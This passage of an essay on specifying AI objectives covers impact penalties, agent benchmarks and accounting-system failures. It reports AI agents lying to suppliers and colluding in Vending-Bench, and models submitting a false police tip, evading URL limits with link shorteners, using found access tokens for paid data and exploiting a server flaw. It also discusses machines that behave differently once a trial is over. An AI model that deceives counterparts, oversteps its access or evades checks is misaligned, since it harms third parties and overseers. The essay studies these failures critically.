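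McCarthy's solution was a method called circumscription, in which a program assumes that things are normal unless its information implies otherwise. The rule becomes "a boat can cross the river unless something is wrong with it." If the program later learns of a leak, it withdraws its conclusion that the boat will get across. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Practical robots often use a simpler method. They try an action, check whether it worked, and make a new plan if it didn't. A delivery robot that finds a door locked can look for another door without a list of everything that might be wrong with doors.

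These methods work less well for missing precautions. A locked door stops the robot, but nothing stops the care-home machine from reading the letters, and its success gives no sign of a problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that write and run code, calls this "harmful success". A system might finish the requested job but also delete unrelated files or weaken a computer's access controls. The user sees that the job is done and may not look for damage.

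Assuming that everything is normal is also more dangerous here. A machine that wrongly assumes a boat is sound may fail to cross the river, but one that wrongly assumes an action is permissible may do something people would have forbidden. People could instead forbid everything not explicitly allowed, but then they would have to list every permitted action instead of every prohibited one.

### The frame problem

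To plan ahead, a machine also needs to know what its actions will leave unchanged. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is that a formal description of an action specifies what changes but does not imply that everything else stays the same. If a robot carries tea into the lounge, its program cannot deduce that the walls are still green without a rule that carrying tea does not change the color of walls. Covering every combination of 100 actions and 1,000 facts this way could take 100,000 rules, nearly all trivial.

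STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, avoided most of these rules by giving each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Carrying the tea deletes "the tea is in the kitchen" and adds "the tea is in the lounge". The program leaves every other fact unchanged, so the programmer has to anticipate indirect effects. If a cup is on a tray, moving the tray moves the cup too, but a program whose lists mention only the tray will still record the cup as being in the kitchen.

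Newer systems usually rely less on handwritten lists. Some learn from data to predict the effects of their actions, some run simulations, and robots can look at the room again after each step. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can often predict that a cup will move with its tray even if nobody wrote a rule saying so. These models can still miss effects that are unusual or that nobody describes.

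Even a complete solution to the frame problem would not supply the missing precautions. A robot could predict with certainty that its shortcut would break a vase and still take the shortcut, because its objective gave vases no weight. But accurate predictions would make possible a more general precaution against changing things unnecessarily.

### Penalties for changing the world

Designers can apply this precaution through an impact penalty, which reduces a machine's score according to how much it changes its surroundings:

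**Total score = task score − weight × impact**

The weight determines how much of its task score the machine will give up to avoid a change. To measure impact, designers need a way to compare the world after an action with some other state of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two approaches from earlier research. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues penalised a machine for making states of the world unreachable. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues had a machine learn which actions are reversible from the order of events it observes. Vases regularly break but never become whole again, so breaking one is probably irreversible.

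Suppose a robot is carrying tea across a lounge, and a chair and a vase are in its way. The chair can stand in either of two places, and the vase can be whole or broken, which gives four possible arrangements of the room. The robot can push the chair aside, which takes slightly longer, or go straight ahead and break the vase. With a penalty weight of 5, two ways of measuring impact lead to different choices:

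| Plan | Task score | Objects changed | Total score | Arrangements lost | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 10 | 1 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 of 4 | 10 − 5 × 0.5 = 7.5 |
| Push the chair | 9 | 1 | 9 − 5 × 1 = 4 | 0 of 4 | 9 − 5 × 0 = 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

If the penalty counts changed objects, the robot breaks the vase, because either choice changes one object and breaking the vase gets the tea there sooner. Increasing the weight could stop the robot from moving at all but would never make it prefer pushing the chair. If the penalty counts lost arrangements, any weight above 2 makes the robot push the chair, because it can always push the chair back. No rule mentions vases, so the same penalty would protect a mirror or a teapot if the robot knew they could break.

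Designers who penalize a machine for its impact must also decide what to compare the world with. If they compare it with the world as it was when the machine started, the machine has an incentive to prevent changes that people make, such as residents eating the biscuits. They could instead compare it with what would have happened if the machine had never acted. But suppose the machine earns points for getting a lonely man to join a choir. Without the machine he would have stayed at home, so his membership counts as impact. Once it has the points, the machine can reduce its penalty by persuading him to leave.

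Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. One remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the man has joined the choir, he would stay if the machine did nothing, so making him leave would count as a new impact.

### When the goal requires large changes

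An impact penalty suits a limited task, such as carrying tea, in surroundings that people want left alone, but making people happy often requires changing their lives. Suppose a city asks a machine to reduce loneliness, and the machine considers two plans. It could open clubs and bus routes that change the daily lives of 10,000 people, for a task score of 60 and an impact of 10. Or it could secretly sedate the 2,000 loneliest people, for a task score of 20 and an impact of 2.

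| Penalty weight | Clubs and buses | Secret sedation | Do nothing | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 | Clubs and buses |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Secret sedation |
| 12 | −60 | −4 | 0 | Do nothing |

With a weight of 6, the penalty makes the machine's choice worse. The machine chooses sedation because it affects fewer people, even though people would object that nobody consented. A weight of 2 leads to the right choice here, but it would also permit a harmful plan with a large impact if the task score were high enough. The penalty is the same for good and bad changes of the same size.

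The designers could exempt the changes that the task requires, such as new friendships and bus routes, from the penalty. But they would then have to list which changes belong to the task, and a general penalty was supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary. They could also penalize changes to people's brains more heavily than changes to bus timetables. That would help with sedation, but only because somebody had anticipated it.

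### Tests with limits that nobody stated

Most of these problems come from thought experiments and simple models, but similar ones now arise in practice with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Their instructions usually leave much unsaid, as instructions between people do. For example, the law often recognises that a shop assistant has implied authority, meaning permission to do what the job ordinarily involves even if no one has listed each permitted act.

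*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that training language models to follow instructions also makes them better at filling in what a request leaves out, so an agent built on such a model is increasingly unlikely to choose an openly harmful plan for a harmless goal. It adds that a shopping agent might still exceed its implied authority by accident because it does not understand the consequences of a purchase.

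Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested how well agents fill in those gaps. They wrote 205 scenarios in which a request sounds simple but a good response must respect something the user has not mentioned, such as a privacy boundary, another person's accessibility needs or the risk of a catastrophic mistake. A language model simulates the environment, which the agent can explore to discover the unstated requirement. In a scenario like this, an agent asked to share a folder might open it first and find somebody's medical records inside. The best of the 16 models tested passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

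These scores are from February 2026, and newer models may do better. The scenarios also mix missing precautions with omitted values, since making a document accessible to a blind colleague is partly a matter of what the user wants to achieve. But agents could find the information they needed to pass, so the low scores suggest that they often failed to look for unstated requirements or to act on what they found.

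Asking the user would resolve many of these cases, but agents may not learn to ask just from being shown mistakes. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask for clarification when it was unclear which contact a user meant. Agents may also need examples of other agents asking good questions.

An agent may also understand a limit and cross it anyway, and better understanding of the instructions would not prevent this kind of failure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving agents harmless tasks with a performance target and checking whether they violate ethical, legal or safety limits to meet it. Nobody tells the agents to break the rules or tries to trick them.

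### Running a vending machine for profit

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, studies this kind of conduct over a much longer task. It gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year to make money. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Suppliers may try to exploit it, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The instructions tell the model it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance", so fair dealing improves its score only if it also makes money.

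Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026) reports how three new models behaved. Each model ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed in four games with machines at the same location. In the solo runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, xAI's Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, it took about a fifth off the prices it had actually paid and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning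 showed that it had deliberately invented the number, so simple memory errors do not explain these cases.

Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds, but it considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times and decided against it every time. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds, lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote a policy in its notes of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. None of the three models joined a price cartel.

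*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that some earlier Claude models formed cartels, lied about having paid refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then found that Claude Fable 5 had moved back towards the earlier behaviour and made excuses for it in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its competitive games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

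A model told that only its balance counts could reasonably conclude that hard bargaining is acceptable, since human buyers often bluff about prices. It may also suspect that the suppliers are simulated, in which case its lies harm nobody. Refusing a refund is wrong only if the business owed the customer money. Keeping goods without paying and hiding duplicate shipments are harder to excuse, though they too took place in a simulation.

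Comparing the models is more informative, because they all had the same objective with the same omissions. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Something other than the scoring must have produced this restraint, such as its training, which for some models includes a written charter of conduct. Opus 5.5 refused to collude but lied to suppliers, which suggests that a model can stay within one unstated limit and ignore another.

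Astra's result shows that a model can do well in this simulation without lying. Astra might have earned even more by lying, so the result does not rule out that honesty reduced its earnings.

### Anthropic's report on its own models

Some recent failures involved real organisations, unlike the lies in Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on their web tools. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders cannot fully check this because the company left out many details to protect the organisations involved.

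In the clearest case of a missing precaution, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

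Claude submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police found the tip marked as spam and had never forwarded it to investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

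A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, but it could also have stopped Claude from searching a library catalogue, since a search box is usually a form. A narrower ban on forms that might cause somebody to act would have allowed the search. But Claude would then have to judge what submitting each form might lead to, so the rule would no longer spell out every case.

In other incidents, people had stated a limit and the model crossed it by mistake. In one evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it closed the copy by accident. More precautions would not necessarily have helped in these cases. The models needed to predict more accurately what a button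 would do, or to work in a practice environment with no connection to the real form.

In another case, models deliberately worked around a restriction. Anthropic limits the length of web addresses that some of its tools accept, partly to block attacks hidden in those addresses. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to meet the limit, which defeated its purpose. Similarly, in Bostrom's example, stimulating the brain defeats the purpose of a ban on interfering with facial muscles.

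The cases involving paid data are less clear, because the restriction came from a website and not from the user's instructions. Mythos 5 found working access tokens, a kind of digital pass, in a file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to get data that the government normally charges for. It also used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to search a database without paying. A person can tell fairly clearly from a fee that the owner expects payment, even if the website leaves the data technically accessible. In a more serious case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation.

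Anthropic describes most of the incidents as persistence, in which Claude cannot complete its task as given and works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Many began with unclear or impossible tasks. In response, the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work reliably. It also introduced measures to detect and block such behaviour, which stopped every reported case in its tests. That result is useful, but the company already knew about these cases, so it doesn't show that the measures would stop unfamiliar ones. Repairing a wish after each known failure has the same weakness. Anthropic is also working to fix or remove training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. This may do more to prevent unfamiliar cases, because it addresses a cause of the behaviour.

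There is some evidence that developers can reduce persistence considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could try to complete it by going beyond its authorised target. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test involves a limit that somebody had set, so the result does not show how Astra treats unstated limits. Astra's honesty during the year it sold snacks is encouraging on that point, but GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same generation, lied to its suppliers.

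## The comparison with designing an accounting system

Accounting is one of the oldest business uses of computers, so people have long experience of writing detailed financial instructions for machines. It makes a useful comparison with happiness because its rules are human inventions. Nobody had to discover when overtime begins or how a sale should appear in a ledger. People decided these things and wrote them down. The comparison supports the following argument:

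1. Accounting is a narrow field, and people wrote its rules themselves.
2. Accounting systems still go wrong, because their designers miss cases.
3. Human wellbeing is a much wider subject, and people understand it less well.
4. A written specification of human wellbeing will therefore have more gaps than an accounting system has.

The conclusion is about instruction-level specifications, which spell out every case in advance. The argument moves from an easier task to a harder one, so it works only if accounting systems fail for reasons that would also apply to a specification of happiness. In practice, accounting systems may fail because designers overlook a case, programmers implement a sound design incorrectly, or people exploit rules that work exactly as written.

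### Canada's payroll system

In 2016 the Canadian government introduced Phoenix, a system to pay 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Phoenix had to handle 80,000 rules on matters such as parental leave, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Cost to fix Phoenix pay system to surpass $540 million*. The rules can also affect one another. Suppose a woman receives extra pay for standing in for her manager, goes on parental leave, and then gets a pay rise backdated to before her leave began. Each rule may be clear by itself, but somebody has to decide how they combine. The 80,000 rules form about 3.2 billion pairs. Most will never apply to the same person, but the designers have to find the ones that do.

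The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that the resulting pay errors affected about 30% of employees in one pay run in April 2016 and about 51% in another a year later. By June 2017, the government's overpayments and underpayments to employees totalled over C$520 million.

These figures support the argument less strongly than they seem to, because missed cases explain only some of the errors. In other cases, people knew what the system needed and launched it anyway. In 2012 IBM, which was building the system, told the government that it would cost C$274 million. The approved budget was C$155 million, and the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 important functions instead of asking for more money. One of these was the ability to process requests for backdated pay. The department had itself listed 984 functions that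 Phoenix needed at launch. Auditors examined 111 of them and found that 30 were absent. About a fifth of the remaining 81 had failed their tests, and the department had not tested them again.

The contingency plan is a better example of a missed case. It mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working. Phoenix instead kept running and paid people the wrong amounts, which the plan did not cover. Departments also discovered some of the system's weaknesses only once they were using it. A trial with one department, while the old system went on paying everyone, might have exposed these problems earlier. The executives cancelled the trial because Phoenix had major defects and they did not want to delay the launch.

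Ten years after the launch, the government is still dealing with the consequences. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports a backlog of over 233,000 pay transactions in September 2025, about two thirds of them more than a year old. A preliminary estimate puts the cost of the replacement system, Dayforce, at more than C$4.2 billion. One of the main lessons of Phoenix was to simplify the pay rules before building software to apply them. In 2018 the government and the unions agreed on some changes to backdated pay, but they have made slow progress since. Dayforce will therefore need three custom additions, at almost C$4 million a year, to handle rules that have not been simplified.

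This history weakens the idea that accounting is easy because people wrote the rules. Different negotiators wrote Canada's pay rules in many separate agreements, and someone who writes one rule does not necessarily know how it will combine with all the others. A large payroll is therefore more like human values than it first appears. But if a pay rule is too complicated for the software, employers and unions can agree to change it. Doing the same for happiness would mean changing what people want until it fits the machine's instructions, which is one of the outcomes that a good specification should prevent.

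### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, British post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now known as Fujitsu. Many branches are small businesses whose owners, called postmasters, run them under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the postmaster responsible.

Some of those losses never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that software faults sometimes created false losses and gains, and that some Fujitsu employees knew this before Horizon reached the branches. The Post Office still maintained that the data was always accurate and used it to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held thousands more liable for losses. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful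 prosecutions at about 1,000.

The High Court judge Fraser (2019) examined 29 suspected faults one at a time in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, part of a case brought by about 555 claimants. The two sides' expert witnesses had agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 distinct faults that left lasting errors in branch accounts.

One fault affected postmasters who also ran a part-time "outreach" service, for example from a van or a village hall. In 2015 a postmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch. The error arose as follows:

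1. Horizon logged the user out automatically but failed to close a process that should have ended at that point.
2. When the user logged back in to make the transfer, the delivery screen stayed open after the transfer had gone through, and the Enter key still worked.
3. Each further press of Enter recorded the whole transfer again.
4. The user pressed it three more times, so Horizon recorded £32,000.

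The designers had specified that a transfer of £8,000 should count once, but the program failed to do this, so the error is a programming fault. It supports the argument less than a missed case would, because better programming could have prevented it without any change to the rules. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though, since the programmers had presumably not considered what would happen if somebody was logged out automatically and then came back to make a transfer.

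Horizon shows how hard it is to make even simple rules work reliably on a large scale. Fraser describes its calculations as essentially arithmetic, mostly addition. The difficulty came from the size of the system, which handled about 6 million transactions a day and had more than 100,000 documents describing it. A machine built to make people happy would also need software, and faults in that software would add to the problems caused by any gaps in its objective.

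### Leases just below the line

Other failures involve no mistake by the software or its users. From 1976, if a lease was close to a purchase, American accounting rules required the company to record the asset and a matching debt on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. Otherwise the company could treat the payments as rent and leave the debt off. A lease counted as close to a purchase if it met any of four tests. Two of them were whether the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life and whether the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value in today's money.

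An airline that leased a $100 million aircraft had to record the debt if the payments were worth at least $90 million, but not if they were worth $89.9 million and the lease met none of the other tests. Companies and their advisers therefore wrote contracts that fell just below the thresholds.

In 2005, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that companies had committed to about $1.25 trillion of future lease payments that did not appear on their balance sheets. Much of this was ordinary rent, so the figure does not measure how much companies had deliberately hidden. New standards took effect for listed companies in 2019 and put nearly all leases of more than a year on the balance sheet. This removed the incentive to aim for 89.9%, but gave companies a reason to write leases of exactly a year.

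Leases are the closest of these examples to Bostrom's "make us smile". The companies understood very well that the rule was meant to show investors how much a company owed, but they followed its wording in a way that defeated that purpose.

Accountants rely on judgement as well as detailed rules. British law requires a company's accounts to give a "true and fair view" of its finances, and in special circumstances the directors must depart from a rule if following it would mislead. This requirement covers unforeseen cases by relying on the judgement of directors and auditors. An instruction-level specification of happiness would have no such provision, since its purpose is to leave nothing to judgement.

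### Errors that survive checking

Careful review removes many errors but seldom all of them. Suppose a spreadsheet contains eight errors and three people check it separately. Each finds five, and together they find seven, so one error remains. A fourth person might find it, but this is less likely if all four have the same training and make the same assumptions.

Requirements, the written descriptions of what software should do, can cause serious errors even when the programmers are highly skilled. The requirements may differ from what users need, or the programmers may misunderstand how the software connects with the rest of a system. If the requirements for a payroll program never mention backdated pay, testers who compare the program with its requirements will find nothing wrong.

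Such a gap is the kind of failure the second premise describes, unlike Phoenix's tight budget or Horizon's badly closed process. But even many such gaps in accounting systems would not show how the number of gaps grows as a subject gets wider. Extending the argument from accounting to happiness depends on the plausible assumption that a wider subject contains more cases to miss.

### What double-entry bookkeeping catches

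Accountants have had a systematic way to find mistakes since the 14th century. In double-entry bookkeeping, they record every transaction at least twice, with equal debits and credits. If a shop sells a table for £500 on credit, the bookkeeper records a £500 debit for the money the customer owes and a £500 credit for the sale. Total debits should equal total credits, and accountants check this with a trial balance.

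Suppose the shop's books stood at £2,000 on each side before it sold the table.

| What the bookkeeper records | Total debits | Total credits | Do the books balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the sale | £2,500 | £2,500 | Yes |
| Only the customer's debt | £2,500 | £2,000 | No |
| Nothing | £2,000 | £2,000 | Yes |
| The whole sale twice | £3,000 | £3,000 | Yes |
| Both sides, but as £50 | £2,050 | £2,050 | Yes |

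Only one of the four mistakes unbalances the books. The trial balance detects only entries that contradict each other, so it doesn't reveal when an entry was never made.

A trial balance is still a very useful check. Dr Worden, the Post Office's expert witness in the Horizon case, explained that bookkeepers once had to leave their desks and count the stock to find an error. This was expensive, so they did it rarely, and by then several mistakes might be mixed together. A trial balance needs only the books, so bookkeepers can do it often and find mistakes soon after making them. The size of the difference is also a clue. If the two sides differ by £500, a sensible first step is to look for an entry of £500.

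Databases have similar checks. For example, a designer can make a database reject any invoice to a customer who is not on file. This check will not detect that someone forgot to invoice an existing customer.

Horizon used double-entry checks as well. The version introduced in 2010 confirmed that each group of transactions added up to zero before sending it to the central database. A repeated cash transfer can pass this check, because every repetition is complete and balanced. Another fault, which affected about 60 branches in 2010, did break the rules of double entry by removing a discrepancy from the postmaster's screen but leaving it in the central accounts. The final balance report contained no explicit warning, so a postmaster who did not read it closely might never have known.

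The same limit applies to checking a written objective for consistency. Suppose a care home's machine has one instruction to lock the garden at nine and another to let residents use it until ten. A program could find that contradiction. But if the designers never thought to write "do not read private letters", the program would not find the omission, because the other instructions are consistent without it. A mathematical proof that the machine follows its instructions would not reveal the omission either, because it compares the machine's behavior with the instructions, not with what the residents would want.

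### Checking against the world outside

Accountants can find a sale missing from a shop's books by checking other evidence. The customer's £500 will eventually appear on the shop's bank statement, and if the customer never pays, a stock count will show that a table is missing. The bank keeps its own records, so a mistake in the shop's books does not alter them.

This kind of check worked quite well for the repeated transfers. Fujitsu later found 112 possible cases from 2010 to 2015. In 108 of them, the Post Office had corrected the amount or the postmaster had reversed the duplicate. On the evidence before the court, no postmaster had to pay for a loss this fault had created.

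However, correcting the amounts did not reveal the cause. A repeated transfer looked exactly like a postmaster's own mistake, so staff could correct each one without suspecting the software. Fraser found that neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office knew about the fault until late 2015, although most of the cases had happened by January 2011. People who correct a machine's bad decisions one by one could likewise miss a gap in its objective that causes them all.

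A discrepancy also does not show which record is wrong. If Horizon records £24,000 more than the branch has in its safe, either somebody has taken the money or the software has recorded money that never existed. The Post Office repeatedly chose the first explanation. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they received Horizon, so the Post Office had outside evidence, but it trusted the computer instead. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published the volumes that will set out who knew about the faults.

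A machine that promotes happiness would raise the same kind of dispute, but its operators would have no evidence as solid as cash in a safe. If its sensors indicate that a man is happy and he says he is miserable, they must decide which to believe. They might believe him, but the machine may have influenced what he says, through flattery or by lowering his expectations. A shop's bookkeeping software has no comparable influence over the bank, so the comparison with accounting is too optimistic.

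The comparison is also somewhat too optimistic about reversing mistakes. A government can repay an underpaid clerk with interest, but no payment could restore the feelings of someone whose brain a machine had altered. Accounting errors can also do permanent harm when people act on them. Some postmasters went to prison or became bankrupt because of false losses in their accounts, and some died before the courts overturned their convictions. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation in 2025.

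In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. Payroll must be exact, so an employee who receives C$1,995 instead of C$2,000 has an error in their pay. Happiness doesn't require that precision. A machine that made people nearly as happy as they could be would be a great success, even if every decision it made was slightly wrong. The 51% of Canadian employees who had pay errors is therefore not comparable to the share of people whom a specification of happiness would fail, which depends on how many of its errors would be large.

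People can also recognise some large errors without consulting a rule. A clerk may need someone to work out whether C$1,995 is the right amount, but almost anyone can see that a permanently paralysed smile is not happiness. Being able to recognise such errors does not help people list them all beforehand.

### Software that looks for the gaps

The most important difference is that ordinary accounting software does not search for its own errors and exploit them. Phoenix did not search for ways to underpay people. Horizon repeated a transfer only when a user happened to follow a particular sequence of steps. This happened 112 times in nearly six years, or roughly once in every 100 million transactions, at 6 million transactions a day. The fault affected only transfers to outreach branches, so most transactions could not have triggered it, but it was still very rare.

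Now suppose somebody gives a capable machine control of a branch, with the objective of making the recorded transfers as large as possible. Finding the fault and pressing Enter repeatedly would serve that objective. The software still has the same single fault, but an event that used to happen about once or twice a month across the country now happens all day. The number of gaps in a specification is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do. In ordinary software, a gap that affects one case in 100 million causes trouble about that often, but with enough optimisation pressure the machine may choose that case every time, as the proofs about omitted values also suggest.

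This happened with leases, where people did the searching. If companies had written their leases without thinking about the accounting rules, only a few would have come out at 89.9%. Many did because managers wanted to report less debt and paid advisers to find out how. The 75% and 90% thresholds lasted for more than forty years, although accountants and regulators knew that companies were designing contracts around them.

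The example is partly encouraging, because company accounts remained useful throughout that time. Companies had to disclose many of their future lease payments in the notes to their accounts, so careful investors could estimate the missing debt, and standard setters eventually changed the rules. Imperfect rules can work tolerably well when the people exploiting them have limited power and others can observe the results and respond. Managers who leased aircraft could do little to prevent others from responding. Whether imperfect rules would work as well for a machine depends on whether it leaves people able to respond.

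### Could people test a machine's grasp of happiness?

Programmers do not expect to write perfect software, so they test it, usually by comparing its output with an answer they already know is correct. To test a payroll program, a tester can work out by hand that 40 hours at C$30 an hour comes to C$1,200. Testers could try to check a machine's understanding of happiness the same way, but they would need a source of correct answers.

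One source is people's judgements. Engineers could train the machine much as they train software to read handwriting, by showing it examples that people have labelled and having it refer ambiguous cases to people. They could keep some labelled examples back and check whether the machine labels them the same way. This test would expose many misunderstandings, but like the photographs of smiles, it covers only the kinds of situation that people have thought to label.

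Another proposal is to have the machine work out what people want from their behaviour or from detailed brain scans, because people describe their own wishes badly. Some evidence supports this. For example, men have explained why they chose a photograph they had in fact rejected. But if people's own accounts are unreliable, the tester can't use them to check the machine's answers. Suppose the machine examines a woman who has always dreamed of running a restaurant and reports that she does not really want to. She disagrees. The machine may be right, or it may have a fault. Her opinion cannot settle the matter, because the machine is useful only if it is sometimes right when she is wrong.

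Testers could still check the machine's predictions. They could record what it expects of 1,000 people who are about to open restaurants, ask them how they feel five years later, and compare its forecasts with their own. If the machine did consistently better, people would have a good reason to take its advice. Building such a record across the important parts of life could take decades. The record would also test only how well the machine predicts people's later reports, and a satisfied answer after five years does not establish that satisfaction is the right aim.

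A more theoretical approach is to prove in advance that the machine is a reliable investigator. Designers would write a precise description of good scientific reasoning, prove that the program follows it, let the machine study human beings, and check a sample of its findings. This is attractive because a description of good reasoning might be much shorter than a description of human happiness. But the designers could leave something out of that description too, and the proof would not reveal the omission, just as a trial balance does not reveal an unrecorded sale. A proof about how the machine learns also does not show that what it has learned is true. Much of what it has learned may be stored as millions of numerical settings, which nobody can check line by line against a definition of happiness because there is no agreed definition.

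Designers could also run a small trial first, as the Canadian government planned to do with Phoenix. A payroll trial is especially informative because testers can calculate the correct pay for each employee. A care home could let a machine suggest activities for a few residents while the staff continued to make the decisions, and then compare its suggestions with theirs. This would probably reveal many ordinary mistakes at little risk. It would reveal less about what the machine would do with more power, because a small trial can't show how it would use options it doesn't yet have. Payroll software also calculates test and real payslips the same way, whereas a sufficiently capable machine might recognise the trial and behave differently once it was over.

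## Whether a machine that understands us needs exact instructions

Payroll software can't infer what its designers meant, so a gap in its rules remains until somebody finds it. A machine that understood people might fill many gaps by itself. If it knew that nobody who asks for happiness wants to be sedated, its designers might not have to forbid sedation. This would work only if the machine acted on what it knew, and researchers disagreed about whether it would long before any machine understood people well enough to test the question.

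### Loosemore's argument

Richard Loosemore, who took Hibbard's side over the smiling faces, objects to a whole family of disaster stories. In one, which Gary Marcus told in the *New Yorker* in 2012, an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In MIRI's version, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore argues that such stories contradict themselves:

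1. To put everyone on a drip by force, a machine would have to be so intelligent that nobody could stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. It would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that new evidence can overturn old conclusions, and that it often has to cut a calculation short.
3. It would also have overwhelming evidence that the drip is a mistake, because its programmers would tell it that they had meant something else by happiness.
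4. The story requires the machine to go ahead anyway, as if its conclusions could not be wrong. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
5. A machine that knows it is fallible but acts as if it were infallible is incoherent. It would presumably have ignored evidence in the same way while it was learning, so it would never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore argues that the machine is inconsistent, whatever it values. His argument does not assume that intelligent machines share human morality, so critics cannot answer it just by pointing out that an intelligent machine need not be kind.

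Loosemore also proposes a safeguard in the form of code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and objected that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why the machine would not check that plan with them first. In his view, the objection works only if the machine puts efficiency above everything else, and designers can give efficiency a much lower priority.

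Asking people's permission is a good safeguard against the brain surgery, but a weaker one against milder kinds of influence. The machine has to describe its plans to ask about them, and it cannot ask permission for every choice of words. It might call the drip "a new treatment for distress" and not mention that nobody will be able to refuse it. The designers would then need to specify what an honest description includes.

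### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

The main reply to Loosemore is that a machine can know what people meant without being motivated by it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that a superintelligence might understand human values better than its makers do and still pursue the objective they originally gave it. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes the central step of this argument, which is that programmers do not fully understand human values when they write the objective, and that their imperfect understanding continues to determine what the machine does long after the machine understands those values better.

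One remedy is to tell the machine to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to understand them. However, programmers would have to code that instruction while the machine is still too simple to know what "the right values" means. They would have to give it signs for recognising those values, and the signs could be wrong.

A commenter on Loosemore's essay imagines programmers who write a definition of benevolence, B001, and build a machine to maximise it. The machine later works out that they meant something else, B002. But its program still makes it maximise B001, and nothing in B001 gives it a reason to switch.

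Similarly, people can understand how evolution shaped their desires and still keep those desires. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes points out that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, yet people who learn this do not decide that contraception is abhorrent.

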